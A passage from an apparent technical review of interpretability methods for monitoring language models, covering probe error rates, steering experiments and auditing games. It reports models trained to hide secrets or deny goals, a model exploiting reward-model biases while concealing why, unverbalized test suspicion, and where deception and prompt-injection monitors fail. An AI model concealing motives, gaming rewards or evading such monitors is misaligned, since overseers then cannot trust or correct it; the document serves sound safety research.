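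The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that the original oracle can rank sycophantic replies above others fairly well on one task. It may do this by text inversion, since the wording of a chain of thought can show signs of sycophancy.

Researchers can also reduce the effect of such habits through how they ask the question. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or deployment, then asked again with the options reversed. It compared the scores for the two words and averaged over both orders, so a preference for the last option would largely cancel out.

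### When the attribute is rare

Test sets often contain equal numbers of positive and negative cases, but in real use the attribute may be rare. Suppose 1% of conversations contain a deliberately unhelpful reply. A detector catches 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 5% of the rest. In 10,000 conversations, the results would be:

| Conversations | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with the attribute | 90 | 10 |
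| 9,900 without it | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are right, and this share, about 15%, is the detector's precision. In a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of conversation, its precision would be 95%, because there would be far fewer harmless conversations to cause false alarms.

Accuracy is even more misleading here. The detector classifies 95% of the conversations correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would get 99% right.

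A precision of 15% can still be useful. A reviewer who reads every flagged conversation finds 90 of the 100 unhelpful replies by reading 585 conversations instead of 10,000. The same precision would be a poor basis for automatic action, such as blocking a reply, because more than five out of six blocked replies would be false positives.

Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise the precision to 48% if the detector still caught 90% of cases. But a stricter threshold usually misses more cases, and the AUC doesn't show how many more. A detector with an AUC of 0.83, as in the sycophancy task, would typically catch about 38% of cases at a 5% false-alarm rate, if the scores for cases with and without the attribute follow bell curves of equal width. If 1% of conversations had the attribute, only about 7% of that detector's alarms would be correct.

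### Error rates on new data

Because rare attributes require few false alarms, some researchers report how many cases a probe catches when the threshold allows false alarms on only 1% of the negative examples. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, did this for several probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table compares new examples from the training collection with examples from elsewhere:

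| Attribute | Test data | AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Same collection | 0.976 | 86% |
| Sycophancy | Arithmetic | 0.879 | 20% |
| High stakes | Same collection | 0.996 | 94% |
| High stakes | Real chats with an assistant | 0.755 | 7% |
| Deception | Same collection | 1.000 | Too few examples |
| Deception | Role-played lies | 0.706 | 8% |

The sycophancy probe was trained on replies about cities, translations and companies. Its AUC still looks good on arithmetic, but it misses four out of five sycophantic replies there. If 1% of replies were sycophantic, about 17% of the arithmetic replies it flagged would be sycophantic, compared with 47% on the training subjects.

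A conversation is "high stakes" if it could have serious consequences, such as one in which someone asks about the risk of a dam failing. The training examples were single messages written by GPT-4o, while the real chats had several turns. Bajwa and Poesio think a larger model would do better, since earlier work reported an AUC of about 0.96 on these chats with a 70B model, but they didn't test one.

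Two probes with similar AUCs can catch very different shares of sycophantic replies at a strict threshold. On arithmetic, the probe in the table had an AUC of 0.879 and caught 20% of these replies, while another probe had an AUC of 0.861 and caught 5%. Someone choosing a probe for a monitor with a strict limit on false alarms should therefore compare catch rates at that limit.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested deception probes for Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest had AUCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A general probe, trained with the same kind of instructions as the 2023 honesty vector, had an average AUC of 0.689. On one set of lies told under pressure, its AUC was 0.374, so it usually gave an honest reply a higher deception score than a lie.

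The team then trained probes with instructions aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. Choosing the best of these probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. They chose after seeing the test results, so 0.797 is an upper limit on what someone could expect without labelled examples. The single probe they chose in advance averaged 0.721.

Broader training data can help a lot. In the hidden-goal test described earlier, Hollinsworth and colleagues caught 94% of the false denials with 3% false alarms, using a threshold set on the training data.

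An average can also hide a kind of case that a probe almost always misses. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a lie detector with an AUC of 0.94 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.98 for Llama-3.3-70B. The detector distinguished lies the model was told to tell from truthful answers almost perfectly, but it barely distinguished lies the model told without an instruction, which are usually the ones a monitor is meant to catch. If 90% of the lies in a test were instructed and the detector ranked them all above the truthful answers, it could rank the other 10% at random and still have an AUC of 0.95.

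### What counts as a false alarm

A false-alarm rate depends on the harmless examples in the test. *Prompt injection* is an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads, such as a web page. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested probes for such attacks on two kinds of difficult harmless examples. "Clean twins" match the attacks but contain no injection, and "look-alikes" resemble an injection but are harmless. A standard probe flagged a median of 80% of the twins and 98% of the look-alikes. Training on matched harmless examples reduced these figures to 17% and 11%.

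In applications that the new probe was not trained on, it ranked attacks above their clean twins better than the standard probe did (AUC 0.85 against 0.78). But its scores were lower overall and nobody had adjusted the default threshold, so it flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 95% for the standard probe.

The difficult cases for a helpfulness monitor would include polite refusals, stories about unhelpful people, and the curt but useful answers discussed earlier.

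Error rates also depend on the unit being counted. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that carry out tasks, such as returning a purchase, and then report what they did. A probe for false reports had an AUC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive runs and 295 others. It caught 7 of the 37 deceptive runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%.

But these false-alarm rates are per turn, while the catch rates are per run, and the runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms occurred independently, a rate of 1% per turn would flag about 15% of honest 16-turn runs at least once, and 5% would flag 56%. False alarms within a run are probably related, which would lower these figures, but catching every deceptive run at a 5% per-turn rate would probably still mean flagging more than 5% of honest runs.

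The probe also read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash while that model processed transcripts written by Gemini models. It therefore detected signs of a false report in the text, as GLM-4.7-Flash represented it, and its error rates don't measure how well a probe would work on the deceiving model's own activations.

### Keeping the threshold up to date

Even a well-chosen threshold can stop working when the developer updates the target model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a newer version without changing the probe or threshold. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. No AUC in their main comparison changed by more than 0.0058.

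This can happen when an update raises all the scores by a similar amount. The order stays the same, so the AUC does too, but many harmless prompts now score above the old threshold. In the six-reply example, adding 0.10 to every probability would leave the AUC at 0.89, but with the threshold at 0.08, the oracle would flag all six replies.

A developer who has kept a set of harmless prompts can easily correct the threshold. Shire and Kim ran their stored prompts through the new model and moved the threshold until the probe again flagged 1% of them. In the nine comparisons where they tested this, it returned the false-alarm rate to its target without new labels. The adjustment does not show whether the probe still catches as many harmful prompts. Checking that requires labelled harmful prompts.

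### Vague answers and invented details

Unlike a yes or no, an oracle's sentence can be correct but too vague to be useful. For example, the answer that a model "is considering how to proceed" is true of almost any conversation. A more specific answer, such as that the model doubts its third calculation, is useful if true but much easier to get wrong. Researchers therefore have to score specificity and correctness separately.

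Jakkli and colleagues collected 77 answers from an oracle about 33 solutions to problems in subjects such as geometry, logic and physics. Claude Opus judged 49.4% of the answers to be vague or generic. This figure measures only vagueness, so the other answers include specific ones that were wrong.

Bauer and colleagues scored both faults before and after improving their training recipe. Higher scores are better on both scales. The specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205, where 0 is the level expected by chance. The score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, excluding an early step in which inventions became more common. Bauer and colleagues attribute that step to the new training questions, which taught the oracle to make more specific claims and so gave it more chances to make detectable mistakes.

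The 84.6% is an average of four tests: whether an answer is obviously wrong, whether it identifies the subject of the problem (one oracle confused ice cubes with hen houses), whether it notices missing information, and whether it predicts a number correctly. It is not the share of answers that were free of invention. An oracle could raise the average by getting better at naming subjects while inventing just as many details about the model's reasoning.

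### Asking repeatedly

One way to reduce wrong answers is to ask the same question several times with some randomness and keep only answers that recur. Bauer and colleagues tested this on models fine-tuned to hide a secret word. Without filtering, the oracle named the right word 46.6% of the time. They took ten answers per item and kept the item only if at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the items, and the oracle was right on 94.3% of them.

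Without the filter, the oracle would have named about 466 words correctly in 1,000 items. The filter keeps 194 answers, of which 183 are right. It removes nearly all the wrong answers, but also about 280 right ones, or roughly 60% of the correct answers. The answers it keeps are also likely to be for the easy items. If no answer about a hidden motive passes the filter, that is only weak evidence that the model has no such motive.

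Agreement also shows only that an oracle is consistent, so it filters out random guesses but not errors that come from the decoder's own knowledge or habits. The decoder that inferred Pakistan from the name Mohammad Aziz would probably do so ten times out of ten, and its false claim about what the target had learned would pass the filter.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested whether agreement can serve as a probability. A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They ran four oracles on secret-word models, with 6,000 samples for each method. The table gives the range across the oracles. Here the AUC is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, and the calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy,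 in percentage points:

| Source of the confidence | Right answers | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle states a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 | 56–78 |
| Agreement among 20 answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 | 6–18 |
| Scoring each of 20 listed words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 | 8–13 |

Asking an oracle how confident it is gives no useful information. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time. Agreement among an oracle's answers works much better as a measure of confidence, and five secret words with known answers are enough to choose how much randomness to use. A low calibration error isn't sufficient, because an oracle that is right 40% of the time could achieve it by always reporting 40% confidence, which would not help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

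The best method gives the oracle a list of possible words and compares the probability it assigns to each. Most of the wrong free-text answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password" rather than any of the 20 words. The list method found the right word for a third to a half of these samples, so the oracles had more information than their written answers showed.

This method requires knowing the possible answers in advance. That is reasonable for a question such as whether a reply will be helpful, evasive or deliberately wrong. When an investigator doesn't know what a model might be hiding, Torrielli and colleagues recommend using agreement to decide which answers to check first, since some confident answers will still be wrong.

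## Testing whether the attribute that is read affects behaviour

A method may read an attribute accurately from information in the activations that the model never uses. A high helpfulness score would then predict helpful replies, but the information behind it would not contribute to them. To find out whether an attribute affects behaviour, researchers have to change the activations or the model itself and look at what the model writes.

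### How information can be readable but unused

Each later step of a model's computation responds only to certain combinations of the numbers in an activation. Take the invented reading vector for helpfulness from the first section, (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose later layers decide whether to answer directly by using a different weighted sum, with weights (0.8, −0.6, 0):

| Activation | Numbers | Helpfulness score | Sum that later layers use |
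|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1, 5) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| A after steering | (3.2, 2.6, 5) | 4.0 | 1.0 |

Adding twice the reading vector doubles the score, but the sum stays at 1.0 because the two sets of weights are at right angles. The score could still predict direct answers if messages that raised the score also tended to raise the sum.

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature was active in 88.4% of texts about conscientious reactions and 9.6% of texts about unconscientious ones. But steering with this feature hardly changed the model's answer when they asked how it would behave in a complex situation. The answer was that it would "remain calm and focused" at every steering strength, positive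 or negative.

A feature for extraversion distinguished the texts less sharply (93.4% against 25.8%), but steering with it clearly changed the model's description of its own behaviour, from kind and respectful to full of energy. Each example shows answers to only one question, but together they illustrate that how accurately a feature detects an attribute is a poor guide to how much it affects the model's behaviour.

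### Four kinds of evidence

Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of experiment. The table applies them to a helpfulness vector:

| Kind | Experiment | What a positive result would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Score new replies and compare the scores with users' ratings | The score predicts helpfulness |
| Manipulation | Add or subtract the vector and have users rate the replies | Changing this part of the activation changes helpfulness |
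| Termination | Remove the part of each activation that lies along the vector and see whether ratings fall | The model needs this part to be as helpful as usual |
| Recovery | Remove helpfulness completely, put back only this part and see whether ratings rise again | This part is enough to restore helpfulness |

Everything in the previous section on error rates concerns correlation. So does the link between the Assistant Axis and harmful replies.

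In a manipulation experiment, raters shouldn't know which replies the researchers steered, and they should judge both whether each reply solved the problem and whether it sounds friendly. Adding a random vector of the same length as the steering vector provides a comparison, since any large change to the activations can alter a reply.

For termination, researchers can use the following formula, where v is the reading vector:

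activation after removal = activation − (projection / squared length of v) · v

Removing activation A's component along the invented vector, which has length 1, gives (2, 1, 5) − 2.0 · (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 5), whose projection onto the vector is zero. If ratings stay the same after this change, the model may not use this direction, or the same information may also be present elsewhere in the activation.

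Recovery is the hardest test to set up, because removing one component and putting it back simply restores the original activation, and therefore the original behaviour. Researchers have to remove more than the component they put back. For example, they could start with activations from a run in which the system prompt asks for evasive answers, and change only the component along the helpfulness vector to its value in a helpful run. If the replies become helpful, that component is sufficient to make them helpful in this setting.

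Zou and colleagues used LLaMA-2-Chat-13B to run three of the four experiments on one attribute, how good or bad a situation is. In the manipulation experiment, they cut off 250 descriptions of situations in the middle and had the model write 40 more tokens for each, once with the vector added and once with it subtracted. A sentiment classifier then checked whether the continuation was more positive when the vector was added. In the termination experiment, they removed the direction and measured how much accuracy fell.

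Logistic regression classified best but hardly changed the continuations. The prompt difference method did well at both classification and manipulation, but removing its direction caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. So a direction that can steer a model may still be unnecessary for the task. The sentiment classifier measures tone, which is only a rough proxy for how good the described situation is.

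In their honesty experiments, reading raised accuracy much more than steering with a fixed vector did. In the TruthfulQA results given earlier, reading with a truthfulness vector raised the 7B model's accuracy from 31% to between 55% and 59%. When they added an honesty vector to the activations and took the model's most probable answer, accuracy rose only to 34.1%. The two vectors came from different examples, so the comparison is rough. Steering with a contrast vector, which is the difference between the activations that the same input produces under opposite instructions, raised accuracy to 47.9%. Unlike a fixed reading vector, a contrast vector changes with the input, but using it takes more than three times the usual computation.

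Zou and colleagues conclude that a method that reads an attribute well may not be able to control it, and that a reading method deserves more trust if it also allows control.

### Steering with a decoder's gradient

To steer a model with a LatentQA decoder, a researcher writes the desired behaviour as a question and answer, such as "How helpful will the assistant be?" and "It will solve the user's problem." The decoder reads the model's activations and assigns this answer a probability. The gradient of that probability shows how a small change to each number in the activations would affect it. If raising a number slightly would make the answer more probable, the update raises that number.

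One could repeat this until the activations produce the desired answer. Pan and colleagues instead carry the gradient back further and use it to train a small set of additional weights in the target model. The steered model then takes less compute to run, because it doesn't need new gradients for each reply. Their method is therefore a form of fine-tuning in which the decoder supplies the training signal.

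The decoder also supplies the answers used as training goals. The team gives the target model an instruction, such as to avoid stereotypes, and asks the decoder 15 fixed questions about the assistant's persona. The target then processes ordinary requests from Dolly, a public dataset, without the instruction, and training adjusts the target's weights until the decoder gives similar answers about the resulting activations.

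### The stereotype test

Pan and colleagues tested the method on CrowS-Pairs, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in a few words. In one pair, the first sentence says that people who live in trailer parks are alcoholics, and the other says this about people who live in mansions. They measured the average absolute difference between the log-probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences, and how often the stereotyped sentence is more probable, where 50% means no overall preference.

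The LatentQA paper compares its method with four others. Prompting added "Pretend you are unbiased" before each sentence. The method from Zou and colleagues trained weights to imitate the effect of steering vectors. Supervised fine-tuning used unbiased sentences from a similar dataset, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained the model to prefer those sentences to biased ones.

| Method | Gap, Llama-3-8B | Stereotype preferred, Llama-3-8B | Gap, Gemma-3-4b | Stereotype preferred, Gemma-3-4b |
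|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.05 ± 0.09 | 64.3% ± 1.2 | 5.59 ± 0.13 | 57.3% ± 1.2 |
| Prompting | 3.95 ± 0.09 | 67.9% ± 1.1 | 8.44 ± 0.21 | 50.8% ± 1.1 |
| Trained steering vectors | 4.38 ± 0.10 | 61.5% ± 1.2 | 7.88 ± 0.18 | 56.9% ± 1.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.61 ± 0.11 | 64.5% ± 1.2 | 5.28 ± 0.12 | 58.3% ± 1.2 |
| DPO | 3.82 ± 0.09 | 61.7% ± 1.2 | 5.57 ± 0.12 | 51.2% ± 1.2 |
| Decoder's gradient | 3.70 ± 0.09 | 60.9% ± 1.2 | 5.07 ± 0.13 | 47.6% ± 1.2 |

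In Llama, the decoder's gradient was the only method that significantly reduced both measures. But its lead over DPO is small, and if the ± figures are standard errors, as their size suggests, it is too small to show that either method is better. DPO needed about 2,000 labelled sentences, while the decoder needed none for this task.

The reduction is also modest. With natural logarithms, a gap of 4.05 means one sentence is about 57 times as probable as the other, and a gap of 3.70 means about 40 times. Some of this gap is unrelated to stereotypes, because some words are more common than others. In Gemma, the decoder's gradient gave the smallest gap, but prompting and DPO came closer to 50% on the second measure.

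### The Golden Gate Bridge

In 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that it had steered to be obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge. Pan and colleagues tried to produce the same behaviour in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a persona that was not in the decoder's training data. When they asked the steered model how to spend ten dollars, it suggested the bridge's toll plaza. When they asked for a recipe, it gave one for a bridge-inspired grilled cheese sandwich.

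For comparison, Pan and colleagues added a vector built from instructions to love or hate the bridge. The model made puns about suspension bridges and lapsed into gibberish. They suggest that their decoder works better for concepts that don't correspond to a single direction. But they compared a fine-tuned model with one whose activations had been changed directly, and adding too large a vector would probably also produce gibberish.

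In a larger test, the model had to continue negative openings in a positive tone and positive openings in a negative tone. Steering vectors did better at positive continuations, with a sentiment score of 3.19 out of 5 against the decoder's 2.83, while the decoder did slightly better at negative ones.

### Does successful steering show accurate reading?

Pan and colleagues take successful steering as evidence that their decoder reads concepts accurately. The replies about the bridge give this some support. The decoder was not involved when the target model generated them, so the training had changed the target's behaviour. If the decoder's answers had no connection with the activations, its gradients would be unlikely to produce such a specific change.

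However, a decoder that relied entirely on text inversion might also steer a model. To make "The assistant loves the Golden Gate Bridge" a more probable answer, training would have to make the target's activations resemble those of text about the bridge. The target would then probably write about the bridge, even though the decoder couldn't distinguish a model that loves the bridge from one that is reading about it.

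The change to the weights weakens the argument further, because training altered how the target processes every input at every layer up to the 15th. The trained model's behaviour therefore can't confirm the decoder's earlier answer about the original model. Taking gradients from all of these layers in turn also gave better results, although the decoder had learned to read only layer 15. So the gradients were useful even at layers where nobody had shown that the decoder's answers were accurate.

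A more direct test would change the activations and leave the weights alone. In the kettle example, the decoder reads the activations of the user's message and predicts an evasive assistant. A researcher could change these activations just enough for the decoder to predict thorough help, then let Llama reply. As a control, the researcher would also make random changes of the same size. If users found the replies after the targeted changes more helpful than those after the random ones, the decoder would be responding to something that affects Llama's behaviour. The researcher would still need labelled examples to find out how often the decoder is right in ordinary conversations.

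### Steering strength and personality scores

Work on personality has measured how behaviour changes with steering strength. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built vectors for both ends of each of the Big Five personality dimensions (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Each vector is the difference between the model's mean activations for replies written under instructions to express a trait and for replies written under instructions to suppress it.

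They turned a 44-item personality questionnaire into scenarios, because a model's description of itself often differs from how it acts. GPT-4.1-mini scored the steered model's responses. For most traits, the scores rose almost in a straight line as the steering strength went from −1 to 2, with correlations above 0.9. The exception was "dependable", which levelled off. A separate set of questions, scored from 0 to 100, shows the pattern:

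| Vector | Strength −1 | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The model was already so dependable that adding the vector could hardly raise its score. Subtracting the vector lowered the score by about 25 points, which shows that the direction affects behaviour. Positive steering alone would have missed this effect. Helpfulness is likely to present the same problem because developers train chat models to be helpful, so making a model less helpful may be a more informative test than trying to make it more helpful.

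Feng and colleagues attribute the weak effect of the "self-interested" vector to safety training. Another possibility is that the vector represents self-interest poorly. If the model didn't act very selfishly when instructed to, the replies used to build the vector would contain little selfishness.

Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, found a similar asymmetry in three small models. They steered eight styles of thinking from Carl Jung's theory, using the styles only as convenient labels because the theory has little support in modern psychology. With the most effective layer and strength for each style, no score rose more than 10.8 points above its unsteered level on a scale from 0 to 100, but some fell by over 40. The scores come from the steered model's own answers to a questionnaire, so they don't show that anyone would notice a difference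 in its ordinary replies.

### Directions that read well but steer weakly

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. They ran the model on descriptions of the characters and used linear regression to find directions in its activations that predicted the scores. The directions found at the last token of the prompt cleanly separated adjectives associated with the high and low ends of each trait.

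In a test of steering, the model had to choose the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten, half extraverted and half introverted. The last-token direction had read the adjectives well, but it did not reliably steer these choices. A direction from the average over the whole prompt did, and the model moved from one set of statements to the other as the steering strength increased.

Even this direction stopped working when the prompt described an extraverted character. The model then chose according to the description at every steering strength. The researchers saw little effect of steering on open-ended answers, though they judged this by inspection, without scoring the answers.

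The direction may still affect the model's behaviour despite these failures, because Frising and Balcells changed only the activations of the final prompt token. The activations of earlier tokens still contained the character description, and attention could keep retrieving it while the model wrote. Steering at every token would be a stronger test.

A large effect can also mislead if steering damages the model, so a trait score is hard to interpret without the share of valid responses. Zhang and colleagues had a steered model give advice in everyday situations and choose between options that reflected different traits. Steering with a difference of means for neuroticism raised the share of neurotic choices from 21% to 93%, but only 14% of the responses were still valid, meaning that they were coherent and followed the instructions. Steering with a sparse autoencoder feature raised the share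 of neurotic choices to 44%, and 96% of the responses were valid. They had chosen this feature partly for its steering effect and used a different strength for the difference of means, so the result doesn't show that one method is generally better.

Steering can also change other abilities. In the same study, raising extraversion improved scores for expressing oneself and taking another person's perspective, but lowered scores for managing details. So if users rated a steered assistant as more helpful, researchers would need to check whether the vector had changed helpfulness itself or something else that users like.

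### Whether a description reports that an influence worked

A reading can also identify an influence on a model without showing whether it affected the model's behaviour. Sood tested this in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, using two released autoencoders, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model. This is a small study by one researcher, and it didn't include the larger released autoencoders.

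Sood asked each model the same questions with and without an influence, such as a user's stated preference or a claim that most people in a survey chose option C. A case counted as "swayed" if the influence changed the model's answer to the suggested one. The autoencoder described the activation at the last token of the influenced prompt. A simple classifier then used the words of the description to predict which option the influence favoured, which answer the model gave, and whether the model had been swayed.

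On survey questions about opinions, the classifier predicted the model's answer with an AUC of at least 0.98. It also predicted the direction of the influence well, at 0.81 or above where there were enough cases to measure it. But whether the influence had changed the answer was much harder to predict:

| Influence | From the description | From the model's answer alone | From a linear probe on the activation |
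|---|---|---|---|
| User's background and preference | 0.601 | 0.616 | 0.683 |
| Claimed survey result | 0.577 | 0.579 | 0.859 |

The descriptions were no more informative than the answer itself. The probe did better, especially for the survey claim, so the activations contained relevant information that the classifier couldn't find in the descriptions. The probe may have detected which questions the model is easily swayed on, rather than that it had been swayed.

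The classifier did much better on another dataset, about sycophancy, where it reached 0.83 to 0.92. That dataset has only 32 distinct claims, and the influence changed the answer in 47% of cases, compared with 6% to 23% for the survey questions. Sood thinks the sycophancy dataset was simply an easier test.

The information may be missing because training never rewarded it. Sood added a sentence to each description stating that the user's opinion had, or had not, influenced the model. The true sentence did not help the reconstructor rebuild the activation any more than the false one did. This fits the explanation, but the reconstructor may also have failed to use an unfamiliar sentence added at the end.

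The classifier works from words and word pairs, so it could miss a subtler statement that the model had been swayed. Sood found that a language model used as the judge instead often missed even an obvious clue. When every swayed description contained a planted word that appeared in none of the others, the judge picked the swayed description from a pair only 43% of the time for Qwen and 70.5% for Gemma.

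A simpler test for this question, without using activations, is to remove the user's opinion from the prompt, run the model again and compare the answers. Sood used this test to obtain the correct labels.

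## Auditing a model for things it does not say

In an audit, investigators look for faults in a model without knowing whether it has any. Asking the model may not help, since its answers may deny a goal it has, as in the hidden-goal test described earlier. Its activations might still reveal the goal. To measure how often this happens, researchers need models whose hidden goals they already know.

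### How an auditing game works

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues introduced the auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). One team trains a model to have a secret or a flaw that it doesn't reveal when asked. Investigators, who may be people or AI agents, then try to find the secret or flaw with a given set of tools. Because the first team knows the answer, it can count how often investigators find it with each set of tools.

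A game about helpfulness might use a model that gives worse advice to users who mention a certain employer, but denies doing so. Investigators who asked ordinary questions would get good answers and might conclude nothing was wrong. To win, investigators would have to find out which users get worse advice.

### Four games for Activation Oracles

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles in four games. Three of them use models that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to keep a secret:

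- Secret word: each of 20 Gemma models gives hints about a word such as "moon" but never says it.
- User's gender: Gemma models answer as if they knew the user's gender, and deny knowing it when asked.
- Hidden instruction: a Llama model follows an instruction written in base64, a standard code that turns text into a string of letters and digits, without revealing what the instruction is.

The researchers asked each model for its secret, for example with "What gender do you have on file for me?", and got a harmless reply. They then gave the oracle the model's activations on that prompt and asked it for the secret. For each game, they wrote two versions of the oracle's question and kept the one that did better on separate prompts.

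For the fourth game, the team fine-tuned Qwen and Gemma models on harmful advice about finance, extreme sports or medicine, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat. They gave each fine-tuned model and its original the same harmless request, for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The oracle described the difference between the two models' activations. An AI agent read ten such descriptions and proposed what the fine-tuning had been about, and a grader scored the proposal from 1 to 5.

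| Game | Oracle | Best earlier method using activations | Text-only methods, compared with the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 21% | 4% | Equal or worse |
| User's gender | Higher | Lower | Equal or worse |
| Hidden instruction | 59% | 52% | Better |
| Harmful fine-tuning | About 2 out of 5 | About 2 out of 5 | Slightly worse |

The best text-only method for the three secrets was to begin a message in the user's voice with words such as "The secret is" and let the model finish it. Anthropic notes in a summary of the study that this kind of prompting can get the model to reveal the hidden instruction. Base64 is also easy to reverse, so anyone with the complete prompt could have decoded the instruction without a language model.

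On the secret word, the oracle was right about five times as often as the best earlier internal method, but still wrong in nearly four of five cases. The improved oracle from Bauer and colleagues later reached 47% on similar models. In all three games, the question also included the kind of secret to look for, which someone investigating an unfamiliar model wouldn't know.

In the fourth game, a score of 2 means the agent named roughly the right subject, such as finance, without recognising that the advice was harmful. An investigator would know where to look, but would still have to ask the model about money to find the problem. Higher scores may not have been possible, because only the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave many misaligned answers to unrelated questions (18%). The oracle's advantage here was convenience, since it used one fixed question, while the earlier method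 needed about 100 trial runs to tune its settings.

### Signs that Claude suspected a test

Developers test a model in simulated situations where it could do harm. If the model realises that it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do in real use. Claude sometimes writes that it suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to look for cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test but did not write that it did.

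They chose 50 random tokens from Claude's replies in each transcript, had the autoencoder describe the activation at each one, and had a language model judge whether the description referred to a test. A single positive description was enough to count the whole transcript. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand, and agreed with the language model on 97% of them. The table combines results from the study and from Anthropic's summary of it:

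| Transcripts | Share with signs of a suspected test |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Coding sessions inside Anthropic | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Conversations on claude.ai | Under 1% |

In the test of destructive actions, Claude never wrote that it suspected anything. In ten of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of cases showed signs of suspicion, and in seven of those ten, the rate of written suspicion was 0%.

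Nobody can check directly what Claude believed, so the team changed how much the situation resembled a test and checked whether the measure changed too. In one experiment, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone with a sample in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

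They also steered Claude towards or away from a direction for being tested, and the measure rose or fell accordingly in all six evaluations they tried. This is weaker evidence because the steering, like the pirate vector in the earlier experiment, put into the activations what then appeared in the autoencoder's output.

The rule that one description in 50 is enough makes the percentages sensitive to rare errors. If 0.35% of descriptions wrongly mentioned a test, and these errors were independent, the rule would flag 16% of transcripts:

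1 − 0.9965⁵⁰ = 0.16

The low rate on claude.ai shows that errors are not this common in ordinary conversations. But coding sessions are a closer comparison for the two coding tests, and 2 flagged sessions out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 14%. Both flagged sessions were about designing evaluations, which suggests that the measure can pick up the subject of a conversation rather than a belief about it.

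On SWE-bench Verified, some descriptions named the benchmark. Claude may have recognised the task's format, or the verbalizer may have recognised it through text inversion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. A result of 20% doesn't mean that Claude believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

### One motive behind dozens of odd habits

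The same team used autoencoders in a harder auditing game. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive involving reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training. The model was first trained on invented documents about a University of Oxford study that supposedly found 52 preferences shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

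The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It won if its report went beyond listing odd habits and established that the target knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models.

According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, received one with chocolate, and had the autoencoder describe activations across the reply. Some descriptions referred to known biases of reward models, most often at the token that marks the start of the Assistant's turn.

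The researchers trained the autoencoder on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model produced mentions of individual habits but not of reward models. Without such earlier research, someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

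The agent's instructions were to find the root cause of the model's misalignment, which implied that the model was misaligned. The win rates therefore don't show how often the agent would report a hidden motive in a harmless model.

Searching the training data was sometimes more effective than reading activations. Agents that could search only the collection containing the invented documents often looked for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. Autoencoders gave these agents no further benefit, but did help agents that could search all of the training data. Those agents tended to look mainly in the data from the later stages.

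### From a description to other evidence

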